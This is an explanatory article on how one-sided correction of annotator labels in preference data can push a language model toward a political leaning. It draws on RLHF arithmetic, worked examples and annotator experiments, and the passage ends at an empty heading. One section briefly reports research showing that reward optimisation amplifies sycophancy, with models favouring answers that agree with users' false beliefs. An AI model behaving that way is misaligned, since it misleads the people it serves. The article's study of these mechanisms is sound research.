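# Political skew introduced by correcting biased labels in AI training data

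## What label correction is and who carries it out

Label correction is a step in preparing data to train AI language models. Developers pay or recruit people, called annotators, to judge texts or model answers, then train models on these judgments, called labels. Some labels are wrong, and some reflect what the annotator wants to be true. Correction means discarding such labels, giving them less weight, rewriting them, or removing the annotators who gave them. The corrector is whoever decides which labels need this treatment, and may be a reviewer, a research team, an algorithm or another AI model. Correction is one-sided when it flags labels favouring one political side more often than equally sound or equally faulty labels favouring the other. A model trained on the result can lean politically even though the corrector set out to remove bias.

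For example, a user might ask a language model whether a city should cap rents, and the model produces two answers. One focuses on tenants who can stay in their homes and says little about the effect on new construction. The other reverses the emphasis. Both are accurate and about equally well written. An annotator who votes for a party that campaigns for rent caps marks the first answer as better. A reviewer who sees the question, both answers and the choice then has to decide whether the label is biased. The reviewer probably does not know how the annotator votes, and knowing would not settle the matter, since a supporter of rent caps can have good reasons for finding that answer more useful.

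### From a label to a finished model

The annotator's choice is a preference label, a record that one of two answers is better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard way to use these labels. Developers first train a language model to respond to questions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

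The reward model usually uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that an annotator prefers an answer with score r₁ to one with score r₂ is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. If 60 of 100 labels on near-identical pairs favour the answer sympathetic to rent caps, the best-fitting score difference is ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

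In the last step, the language model writes answers to a wide range of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Labels on a few hundred policy questions can therefore affect answers that no annotator read. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs. Correcting a label affects the language model's training with either method.

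Developers now use AI-generated labels alongside human ones. According to Lambert, synthetic data has largely replaced human-written example answers, but leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. A newer kind of training rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics or code. A program can check little of a judgment on rent control, so preferences, from people or from models standing in for them, remain the natural training signal for such questions.

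Reward models also tend to turn divided opinion into firm scores. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on two datasets with several annotators per item. The gap between the two responses' scores was similar whether the annotators had agreed or disagreed, even when training used every label instead of only the majority's choice. If a dataset keeps only the majority's choice, correcting one or two labels can therefore switch an item from a firm preference for one response to a firm preference for the other.

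### Why one label rarely shows its cause

The rent-control label could have come about in several ways, all of which look the same in the data. The annotator may have misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button, which is an honest mistake. They may think a person asking this question most needs to hear about security for sitting tenants, which is valid disagreement because another annotator may reasonably think the opposite. The label is motivated only if the annotator wanted the case for rent caps to be the better one and judged accordingly, penalizing an answer that opposed caps for an omission they would have excused in one that favored caps.

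Annotators often disagree. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair, and in 24% of those in HelpSteer2, where three to five did. They read samples of the divided items and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Differences over length were the most frequent, at 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Factual mistakes and other errors in the answers figured in 14% and 24%. These figures are evidence against treating every dissenting label as an annotator's mistake, but they do not show how often annotators' motives cause disagreement. None of the ten categories covers motive, which would be hard to identify from the answers alone.

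A longer record of an annotator's labels helps somewhat. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors, and separates systematic variation from random variation. Accidental errors should be scattered, while a political motive should recur across an annotator's labels. A sincere difference of values should recur too, so to distinguish it from a political motive, a corrector needs the annotator's reasons or needs to see how the same person judges a comparable pair with the political sides swapped.

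### Forms of correction

Correctors can handle a suspect label in several ways. The simplest is to discard it. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out items with high disagreement. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 automated cleaning methods. Several come in pairs, where one version deletes the suspect labels and the other flips them, so that the rejected answer becomes the chosen one. In one such pair, the language model GPT-4o scores both answers, and the method flags the label if the rejected answer scores higher.

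Flipping labels changes the reward model's scores more than deleting them. Deleting 20 of the 60 labels that favour the answer sympathetic to rent caps leaves 40 labels for each answer, so the two score equally. Flipping the same 20 leaves 40 labels for the sympathetic answer and 60 for the other, which now scores higher by the same margin the sympathetic answer had before.

People rewrite labels too. The leads of the safety dataset *Aegis2.0* (2025) re-evaluated a random 15 of every 100 items, two or three times a week, and sent their corrections back to the annotators with short explanations. A milder option is to keep a label but give it less weight. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a common basis for this, which is to use an annotator's accuracy on items with known answers to decide how much to trust their other labels.

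Other procedures screen annotators rather than individual labels. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a large preference dataset, removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several quality or performance checks. *MultiProSE* (2025), a dataset on propaganda, sentiment and emotion in Arabic texts, had a rule to discard every label from any annotator whose trust score fell below 70%. Such a rule deletes sound labels along with faulty ones.

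Developers can also screen annotators before labelling begins. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), which studies the sentiment of comments on Bangladesh's July Uprising, admitted only annotators who scored at least 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. All 14 candidates passed. Where such a test does exclude people, screening is the hardest form of correction to examine afterwards, because those excluded never produce labels to compare with the rest.

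These accounts are direct evidence of how correction works, but they don't show that it affects one political side more. Whether it does depends on who supplies the standard.

### Where a leaning can enter

The annotator pool may be one source of skew when its majority serves as the reference. Suppose 70% of a pool favours rent caps, five annotators judge each pair of answers, and everyone picks the answer that suits their own view. If the corrector flags any label that departs from the majority of the five, it would flag about 65% of the labels against rent caps and about 8% of the labels in favour. This would happen even if the labels on both sides were equally good and the corrector had no political opinion. Real annotators are less predictable and most items are not political, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

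Reviewers are another source of corrections. *Cheems* (2025), a paper on Chinese reward models, describes an unusually explicit chain of review. Two annotators work independently and must reach 90% agreement. If they differ, they discuss the case using the guidelines "rather than personal judgment". Unresolved disputes go to the data delivery teams, then to the data operations teams, and finally to the algorithm developers. Guidelines may well limit the influence of a reviewer's politics on ordinary cases, but they have failed to settle the cases that reach these later teams.

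Written reasons help reviewers assess labels, but can also influence their judgment. *Cultivating Pluralism* required annotators to justify 28% of their choices in the main phase of collection. Trained auditors and the vendor's managers graded the quality of these justifications, and annotators who repeatedly received low grades were removed. The stated aim was to catch carelessness, copied text and suspected use of AI tools. Even so, an auditor could plausibly grade a weak argument more harshly when it supported the party the auditor opposed.

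Inspecting labels is also probably less reliable on contested topics. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats inspection by a manager or senior annotator as a hypothesis test on a sample of someone's labels. The test makes more errors on datasets where preferences are close to evenly split, because careful and careless annotators are then hard to tell apart. Preferences about rent control are probably split this way.

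The developer influences both the pool and the reviewers, because it writes the guidelines, chooses the items with known answers and sets the thresholds. This influence can affect labels before anyone flags them. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes workers who suppress their own views and guess "what the requester wants" because they fear losing their pay. Outsiders can seldom check any of this. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites analyses showing that the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

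### Two meanings of "bias"

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "bias". In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) distinguish two senses that work on annotation often confuses. In statistics, bias is the difference between the expected value of an estimate and the actual value. In ordinary and psychological usage, it is prejudice against a person or group. If a developer treats the average label of a pool as the truth, any annotator far from that average is statistically biased, but not necessarily prejudiced. The annotator may belong to a community that the text concerns and know more about it than the others do, in which case the average may be the prejudiced judgment.

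The confusion can lead a developer to treat a minority view as an error. The developer adopts the pool's average as the reference. An annotator with less common politics repeatedly disagrees with it, and the quality report lists that person as biased. A manager takes "biased" in its ordinary sense and removes the annotator. The average of the remaining annotators is then further from the removed view, so the next person who holds it looks more deviant. This scenario is plausible, since Fleisig and colleagues cite interview research in which practitioners could not distinguish minority opinions from noise.

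Agreement checks can also miss biased labels, a failure that gets less attention but matters just as much here. An annotator who judges purely by party loyalty will sit close to the average and pass every check if most of the pool favours the same party. Measuring distance from a reference finds unpopular labels, some of which are motivated, but it cannot detect motivated labels that are popular.

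van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, whose experiments found that annotators' ideology and political knowledge can interfere with their reading of political statements, offer a scheme that keeps these cases apart. It crosses two questions: whether the annotators agree, and whether the text has one correct reading.

| | Annotators agree | Annotators disagree |
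|---|---|---|
| **One correct reading** | Valid agreement | Error or bias |
| **Several defensible readings** | Agreement due to a uniform pool | Valid disagreement |

A corrector who relies on agreement in effect assumes that annotators agree when a label is right and disagree only when someone has made an error. The corrector can then mistake valid disagreement for error and miss labels that annotators agree on only because they are too alike. Yeh and Li build the same assumption into their formal definition of data cleaning, which treats a dataset as a mixture of high-quality data with reliable labels and low-quality data, so a label on rent control has to be classed as one or the other.

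### Whether there is a correct label to restore

To call a label wrong, a corrector needs something to compare it with. Machine-learning researchers call this the ground truth, and two papers from 2026 argue that people construct it rather than find it in the data. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction*, argue that reference labels result from decisions about what to observe, who defines the categories and who assigns them. One of their examples is a widely used mushroom dataset whose creator classed species of unknown edibility as poisonous. That was a sensible precaution, but the dataset doesn't record which species they were, and later users have treated the two classes as fact. Munir and colleagues go further and call ground truth a manufactured artifact. They argue that researchers often treat annotators as noisy sensors and so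 mistake cultural difference for random error.

There is good evidence that some labels are simply wrong. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, for 500 pairs of sentences, and explain each label. At least a month later, the same annotators anonymously reviewed all the explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error only if nobody who had given it still stood by their explanation. 37.6% of the items contained an error by that test. In one case, an annotator had marked as true the claim that Jesuits in Asia helped to convert local people, although the source sentence said that they had made little effort to do so. All four annotators, including the one who had given the label, rejected it on review.

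An advantage of this way of finding errors is that the standard comes from the annotator, not from a majority. However, the researchers drew their items from a collection chosen for earlier disagreement, so the rate would likely be lower in ordinary data. A more important limit is that a second look catches slips, whereas a partisan who returns to the rent-control pair after a month will probably make the same choice and defend it.

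The two positions are less opposed than the papers' titles suggest. Högberg and colleagues accept that inattention and lack of expertise produce errors, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that more than one label often remained after their review. In political material, therefore, a corrector may be able to check one part of an item against a source but not another. If one of the rent-control answers had misstated a city's law, and the annotator had chosen it as the more accurate, a reviewer of any party could look up the law and overturn the label. The reviewer would have no comparable source for deciding how much weight sitting tenants deserve against people still looking for a home.

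## How one-sided correction shifts what a model learns

A corrector with nothing to check a label against will make mistakes. These mostly waste data if they fall evenly on both political sides, but they change what the model learns if they fall more heavily on one. The example below uses invented numbers to show how large the change can be.

### A worked example with 1,000 labels

Suppose annotators compare pairs of equally good answers to policy questions, one favouring the left and the other the right. They produce 1,000 preference labels, 500 for each side. On each side, 100 labels are motivated and 400 are sound. A perfect corrector would discard the 200 motivated labels and leave 400 on each side, so left-favouring answers would still receive 50% of the labels.

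This corrector detects motivated labels more reliably when they favour the right. It flags 80 motivated right labels and 40 motivated left ones, and wrongly flags 40 sound right labels and 20 sound left ones, for a total of 120 right labels and 60 left ones. Recall is 80% on the right and 40% on the left, but precision is two thirds on both sides, so checking precision alone would not reveal the difference.

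| Treatment of flagged labels | Left | Right | Left share | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect correction (discard) | 400 | 400 | 50% | 0 |
| Halve their weight | 470 | 440 | 51.6% | 0.07 |
| Discard them | 440 | 380 | 53.7% | 0.15 |
| Rewrite them to the other side | 560 | 440 | 56.0% | 0.24 |

The last column gives the score difference that best fits the labels under the Bradley–Terry formula. If the left-favouring answer wins a share p of the labels, this difference is ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds. After discarding, the difference is ln(440/380), or about 0.15 in favour of the left. Rewriting has the largest effect, as it did with the flipped rent-control labels.

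The skew comes from the 60 extra flags on the right. Of these, 40 are motivated labels whose left-wing equivalents were missed, and 20 are sound labels. A corrector that never flagged a sound label would still leave 460 labels on the left and 420 on the right, a left share of 52.3%. A much less accurate corrector that caught only 40% of motivated labels and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones on both sides would leave 420 on each. In this example, balance depends less on the corrector's accuracy than on whether it makes errors evenly across the two sides.

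Collecting more labels does not fix the problem. With 820 labels left after discarding, chance alone typically moves the share by almost two percentage points, so a shift of 3.7 points is hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 times as many labels, the chance variation nearly disappears but the 3.7-point shift remains. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same argument about annotators who work under stress. The paper proposes a hypothesis and doesn't measure the effect, but the arithmetic holds for any error that consistently goes in the same direction.

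### From a small gap to a visible leaning

The effect of a reward gap as small as 0.15 depends on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use an idealised version of this training, in which a reward gap multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty.

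If the model starts by giving each answer half the time and λ is 1, it ends up reproducing the label shares in the table. A weaker penalty amplifies the imbalance between them. With λ at 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, the model would give the left-favouring answer about 66% of the time after halving, 81% after discarding and 92% after rewriting.

The size of the shift also depends on how often the model already gave the favoured answer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that optimisation makes a behaviour more common when it is over-represented among high-reward answers, and that the change is small if the model already behaves one way almost all the time. In the example, a model that initially gave the left-favouring answer 95% of the time would give it about 99% of the time after discarding, a rise of 4 points compared with 31 for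 the undecided model. One-sided correction should therefore have the largest effect on questions where the model has no settled answer.

The proofs assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, but the researchers also tested the prediction on real reward models. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

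Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) test amplification more directly in *BA-DPO*. They ended each answer in a dataset with a signature, using first names coded by gender and race, and simulated 60 annotators with known biases towards some names. When two answers differed only in the name, the one with a black-coded name won about 67% of the votes. After a small model was trained on these labels by direct preference optimisation, the share of its signatures that used black-coded names rose from 52% to 99%. This is good evidence that training can turn a moderate skew in labels into a near-total one in outputs. However, the skew in the labels was much larger than in the 1,000-label example, and a signature is easier for a model to pick up than a political leaning.

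### Why the labels cannot show who is biased

The example assumes which labels are motivated, but a developer has only the labels and the flags. If the motivated labels had been exactly the 120 flagged right ones and the 60 flagged left ones, 440 against 380 would have been the correct result, and the developer would have seen the same data.

Comparing groups of annotators does not solve this. Suppose group A prefers the left-favouring answer 70% of the time and group B 30%. In log-odds, A's preference is +0.85 and B's is −0.85. Each figure is the sum of two unknowns, how much better the left-favouring answer is and how far the group leans, so at least three explanations fit the figures perfectly.

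| Account | Real advantage of the left answer | A's leaning | B's leaning | Left share after removing the leanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is neutral | +0.85 | 0 | −1.69 | 70% |
| B is neutral | −0.85 | +1.69 | 0 | 30% |
| Both lean equally | 0 | +0.85 | −0.85 | 50% |

More labels would make the 70% and 30% figures more precise, but they would not show which account is right. Adding a third group would not help either, because it would add one more unknown along with one more observation. Ferrara and colleagues prove a general version of this. If annotators' judgments overlap enough, the votes can be used to work out how biased each annotator is relative to the others, but not how much bias they all share. Raising everyone's bias and lowering the real advantage by the same amount leaves every predicted vote unchanged. They call the choice of a zero point "a normative decision", which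 the labels cannot settle.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that anonymous labels reveal even less. An even split could come from annotators who all choose at random, from two camps with fixed and opposite views, or from people who would have abstained if the form had let them. A corrector might reasonably want to treat these cases differently. The paper's remedy is to let annotators abstain and to ask some of them the same question twice. If groups A and B are the same size, two different annotators disagree 50% of the time, while one annotator asked twice gives different answers 42% of the time. The 8-point difference shows that stable camps exist, but not which camp, if either, is motivated.

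Some statistical methods estimate group bias without known answers. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) fits a model that infers the true labels and each group's bias together, and reports accurate estimates. But the method assumes that every text has a true label, and models of this type generally also depend on annotators being right more often than wrong. Those assumptions are sensible for many classification tasks, but not for a preference between two fair answers on rent control, where there may be no correct choice.

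### What could serve as an outside reference

The corrector therefore has to bring in something from outside the labels, and each candidate carries an assumption of its own.

Verifiable facts are the most secure reference. If group A accepts false claims that help the left more often than group B accepts false claims that help the right, that is evidence about A that does not depend on B's opinion. *GFLC* (2025) describes a similar approach in medicine, where a clinical expert checks a small sample of labels, for instance against patients' charts. But a corrector who uses facts as a reference for everything else must assume that a group's errors on checkable items predict its leaning on items nobody can check. The choice of facts also matters, because a test made up mostly of claims that embarrass one party would make that party's supporters look worse.

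Population surveys offer a different baseline for neutrality. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared reward models' scores with Americans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys, and stressed that such questions have no correct answers. Someone correcting labels could similarly adjust an annotator pool until its preferences matched the public's. This assumes that the public's average view is neutral, and someone still has to decide which public to use. Surveys also measure how many people hold a view, not how well an answer explains it.

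The corrector could instead keep only the labels on which both groups agree. In the example, A and B both choose the left-favouring answer 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3) and both choose the other answer 21% of the time. The surviving labels split evenly, so this rule amounts to adopting the account in which both groups lean equally. The rule has some theoretical support. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) examines how to train a model directly on the average preference of several types of user, and proves that any method guaranteed to achieve this can use only the items on which all types agree. In the example, that means discarding the 58% of items on which A and B disagree. The rule also assumes that the developer has picked the right groups and that they deserve equal weight, and it cannot remove a bias that both groups share.

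A developer who chooses none of these references may still be using one without noticing. The default method of Ferrara and colleagues keeps the model's rate from before preference training, which they acknowledge preserves any existing bias.

### When a rule for balance makes things worse

An obvious safeguard would be to require equal numbers on each side, such as the same number of flags. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) is the best-known analysis of the risk in this approach. Its groups are the people being classified, such as men and women, rather than annotators, so its result applies to political correction only by analogy.

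Parity constraints force a classifier to perform equally well for two groups, for instance by accepting the same share of qualified people in each. The trainer can only measure performance against the recorded labels. Suppose a classifier accepts 90% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people in both groups, half of each group is qualified, and the records are correct for one group but wrong 30% of the time for the other. In the second group, 30% of the people recorded as qualified are not. Their measured acceptance rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%, so the classifier appears to perform 21 points worse for that group even though it treats both groups alike.

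Forcing the measured rates to match then makes the classifier worse. Wang and colleagues prove that, when the groups are otherwise identical and one has evenly distributed label errors, the constraint can hold only if the classifier accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. The classifier is then useless for both groups, including the one with clean records. They saw a milder effect in a standard dataset of census records after reversing 30% of the women's labels. Adding the constraint lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men, whose labels they had not changed.

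Parity can also make an unfair classifier look fair. Suppose a classifier has a measured rate of correct acceptance of 80% and of wrong acceptance of 20% in both groups, but 30% of qualified people are misrecorded as unqualified in one group and 10% in the other. The classifier passes the parity check, yet its true rates of correct acceptance differ by 12 points between the groups. When the measured rates are equal across groups, this gap is the difference between the two measured rates (0.6 here) multiplied by the difference in the share of qualified people misrecorded (0.2 here).

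The same thing can happen with flags. In a version of the 1,000-label example, 150 right labels and 50 left labels are motivated, and a rule requires exactly 100 flags on each side. Even a corrector with perfect judgment must then leave 50 motivated right labels in place and flag 50 sound left ones. The resulting 400 to 400 split looks fair, but the rule has made the correction one-sided against the left, because the sound labels alone would split 450 left to 350 right.

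Parity rules don't always backfire. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that requiring equal acceptance of qualified people can recover the best possible classifier when the data under-represent one group's qualified members or mislabel them as unqualified, within limits on the amount of error. The two papers assume different patterns of error, so a developer would need to know which applies before choosing a rule. Wang and colleagues' remedy adjusts training for each group's error rate, but they warn that "correcting" accurate labels could increase inequality. Estimating those error rates for political labels again requires an outside reference.

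### Annotators who respond to the correction

The example assumes annotators' behavior is fixed, but people who want to influence a model may adapt. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that existing training methods give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, and that in the worst case a single strategic annotator can ruin the result for everyone else. With k annotators, any method that removes this incentive entirely can be k times worse than the best policy for the group. They propose a compromise based on the median of the annotators' estimated preferences, which limits how far one extreme person can pull the outcome.

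Annotators can easily manipulate the result by exaggerating their preferences. An annotator who mildly prefers left-favouring answers might honestly choose them 60% of the time, but could choose them every time to make the preference look stronger. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that the incentive to misreport disappears in a limiting case where annotators can change only the direction of their choices, not the intensity.

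Kleine Buening and colleagues deliberately leave after-the-fact correction out of their model, so the effect of a one-sided corrector on such behaviour must be inferred. In the 1,000-label example, a label for the right has a 24% chance of being flagged, compared with 12% for a label for the left. If annotators lose work when their labels are flagged, those on the right have more reason to hide their views, as some of the workers Munir and colleagues describe already do, while those on the left can exaggerate theirs with less risk. The labels would then be skewed before they reached the corrector, and the flag counts would understate the skew.

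### What the example leaves out

Real corrections do not fall evenly across questions. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that errors in preference data depend on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. It matters which items are corrected because reward models average log-odds, not votes. Suppose the left-favouring answer gets 55% of the votes on nine questions and 5% on a tenth. It wins nine of the ten questions, but its average log-odds is about −0.11, so under the conditions that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the average reward would favour the right. A corrector who changed labels only on the tenth question could reverse that.

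The example also has just two kinds of answer. With more than two, the outcome depends on which answers annotators compare. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with a four-response Pew survey question on how likely people were to consider buying an electric vehicle. Standard training would rank the third response first, although Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party each ranked it second or third. A modest change in how often each response appeared in the comparisons moved a different response into first place. Discarding labels also changes those frequencies, so it could alter the ranking even if the corrector flagged both sides equally.

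The simple model's largest omission is generalisation across topics. A reward model uses the same network to score answers on rent control, immigration and cooking. One-sided correction on rent control might affect only answers on that topic, or it might also teach the reward model to reward features that left-favouring answers share on other subjects, such as certain vocabulary or a habit of citing particular institutions. Sound labels on those subjects would counteract this, but the simple model cannot predict which effect would be larger.

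Correcting a model's preference for one feature can also strengthen its preference for another. Ferrara and colleagues tested a method that penalises long answers, at its published strength, on labels from annotators who favoured both length and formatting. The answers shrank to 138 tokens, or word fragments, from about 290 before preference training, and the share with formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% after uncorrected training. Removing only openly partisan labels could plausibly cause a similar shift, with the model making fewer partisan statements but choosing which facts to mention in a more partisan way.

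## Experiments on whether annotators' politics change their labels

The 1,000-label example assumed that one label in five was motivated. Experiments cannot measure the real share, because they compare groups of annotators and rarely show why anyone chose a label. They can measure whether people with different politics label the same item differently, and on which kinds of item. Participants in the experiments below labelled items or rated texts, but did not correct labels given by others. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about correction, relevant because people like these participants might also correct labels.

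### Ratings of toxic language

Much of the early evidence comes from research on toxic language, where annotators mark offensive posts so that a model can learn to detect them. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two online studies in the United States. In the first, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English and five contained swearing. The participants then answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes, including racist beliefs and support for unrestricted speech. The scale for racist beliefs covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

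More conservative annotators rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.44, so political leaning accounts for about 19% of the variation in annotators' average ratings. The racist-beliefs scale was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.57, or about 33% of the variation. Both correlations were slightly weaker for offensiveness ratings, at −0.37 for political leaning and −0.51 for racist beliefs. Annotators' race mattered less. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59.

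These correlations don't show that any annotator changed a label to fit what they wanted. The attitude scale and the rating task partly measure the same belief. For example, one of the posts read "Where is white history month?", and a person who denies that racial inequality exists will naturally see less racism in that question. Sap and colleagues also asked for annotators' own perceptions and chose not to impose a definition of toxicity, so many of the differences could be valid disagreement.

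The second study more closely resembled how developers build a dataset. Its 173 annotators rated 571 posts, and each post was rated by two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. Annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. However, the paper does not list political leaning among the significant or nearly significant associations for these posts. Racist beliefs seem to predict ratings more reliably than political leaning does.

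The direction reversed for the other kinds of post, with conservative annotators tending to rate African American English and swearing as more toxic than liberal annotators did. This makes it hard to correct each annotator's ratings with a single adjustment. Raising all of a conservative's toxicity ratings, on the theory that conservatives are too lenient, would bring them closer to liberals' ratings on anti-Black posts but further from them on the rest.

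### Images, Dutch texts and fact-checks

Labels also differ with annotators' politics in tasks other than judging offensive language. Webb Williams, Casas and colleagues (2025), in *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue*, examined a set of images from the United States and a set of texts from the Netherlands. On a range of tasks, labels differed with annotators' gender and political identity. The differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation, but they could still be small.

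The paper considers three responses: adjusting labels according to who gave them, weighting labels when combining them so that the annotators match a target population, and modelling each group's labels separately. The first two are forms of label correction and need an outside reference, for instance to decide how far to move a conservative man's label.

Fact-checking gives a cleaner test because researchers can measure each worker's error against ratings by professional fact-checkers. Early results suggested that politics mattered. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) gave crowd workers in the United States political statements and a search engine. The workers could separate true statements from false ones reasonably well, but their background affected their objectivity. La Barbera and colleagues found a strong effect of workers'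 political background in a related experiment, which Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) summarise in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*.

Draws, La Barbera and colleagues tested the idea more strictly in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (2022). They first analysed an existing dataset in which 200 American workers had judged statements from American and Australian politics. They converted all ratings to a three-point scale, so a worker's error could range from −2 to 2. The average worker overrated truthfulness by 0.32, and Republican and very conservative workers overrated it more than others did. Workers, especially Republicans, also tended slightly to overrate statements from their own side. The researchers treated these patterns as hypotheses, registered an analysis plan, and then collected new data from 302 workers who completed the task.

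The party effects did not reappear. Workers again overrated truthfulness, by 0.33, but the researchers found no evidence that errors depended on a worker's party (p = 0.23) or on whether that party matched the statement's (p = 0.11). The more workers liked the speaker, the more they overrated the statement, with a correlation of 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in errors. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports the same null result for party with identical statistics, so it should count as the same test, not as a replication.

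The null result is useful but not decisive. A third of the statements concerned Australian politics. American workers have no party of their own there, which probably made the test less sensitive. Only 27% of the new workers were Republicans, and 11% of the people who opened the task finished it. People also tend to like politicians from their own party, so the effect of liking a speaker may include some partisanship that the party measure missed.

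Among the Australian statements, workers overrated those from the Labor Party by 0.51 on average and those from the Liberal Party by only 0.08. The workers were all based in the United States and probably knew little about either party, so the gap more likely came from the statements themselves, or from how they sounded to an outsider, than from political bias. A reviewer who saw only the gap might conclude that the workers favoured the left.

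Some of the advice Draws and colleagues give to people who collect labels could make correction one-sided. They suggest adjusting the judgments of very confident workers, who made larger errors in both datasets. In the first dataset, more conservative workers reported more confidence, so a rule based only on confidence would have affected conservatives more. Those workers were also less accurate in that dataset, which might justify some of the difference. Draws and colleagues also suggest prioritizing workers with moderate political affiliation, but their preregistered test found no effect of party affiliation on errors.

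### Clear sentences, vague sentences and hidden parties

Hiding the speaker's identity, known as masking, could be an easy way to keep annotators' liking for a speaker from distorting their judgment, and Draws and colleagues recommend it where possible. van der Velden and colleagues tested masking in the experiments behind their scheme of agreement and disagreement. They recruited about 2,000 people in the Netherlands in May 2022 and another 2,000 in the United States in January 2023. Participants read short sentences on four topics and said whether the party in each sentence supported a policy, opposed it, or took no stance.

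The experiment randomly assigned participants to see either the party's name or only "X". It also randomly assigned them to read either sentences with an explicit position, such as Republicans saying immigration "should be made more difficult", or vague ones, such as Republicans saying "many immigrants are crossing our borders". The researchers then measured ideological distance, the gap between a participant and the party in the sentence on a left–right scale from 0 to 10.

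A vague sentence has no obvious right answer, so the researchers scored the answers two ways. Strict scoring accepts only "no stance", because the sentence names no policy. Lenient scoring generally also accepts an answer that the party is for or against something, since an ordinary reader would draw on what they know about the party.

On the clear sentences, nearly everyone gave the expected answer and ideological distance had almost no effect. In the Netherlands, each unit of distance changed the chance of a correct answer by about 0.2 percentage points, so people at opposite ends of the scale would differ by about two points. Distance had no meaningful effect in the American data either.

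The effects for the vague sentences were small and inconsistent. Under strict scoring, Dutch participants farthest from a party were about ten percentage points more accurate than those closest to it. Under lenient scoring, Americans farthest from a party were about five points less accurate than those closest to it. The paper describes the American result as contrary to its prediction and, shortly afterwards, as in line with it, which suggests that the result is weak evidence. Three other measures of ideology, including whether participants had voted for the party, showed no ideological bias.

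Political knowledge had a less predictable effect. In the United States, people who knew less about politics were more often correct, while in the Netherlands people who knew more were. The answer key may partly explain this. Someone who knows the Republican position on immigration can reasonably read a remark about border crossings as hostile to immigration, but strict scoring counts that reading as an error.

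Masking the party's name left the effect of ideological distance unchanged in both countries, contrary to the researchers' hopes, though there was little effect to remove. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, masking did reduce misreadings in general. Vagueness lowered the chance of a correct answer by 45 percentage points when participants saw the party's name and by 30 points when they did not. But masking reduced the share who read a stance into a vague sentence only from 85% to 80%, and on immigration it made that mistake more likely.

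These results deserve more weight than most in this area because the samples were large and the Dutch study was preregistered, although the American study and the lenient scoring were not. The paper's abstract says that ideology and knowledge "can interfere" with judgments of political stances, which somewhat overstates the findings on ideology. The task also differs from preference labelling, because participants reported what a party had said, and a person can do that accurately while disagreeing with it. Masking would probably help even less when annotators compare two answers on rent control, because there is no party name to hide and the content shows which side each answer favours.

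### Asking annotators to guess other people's labels

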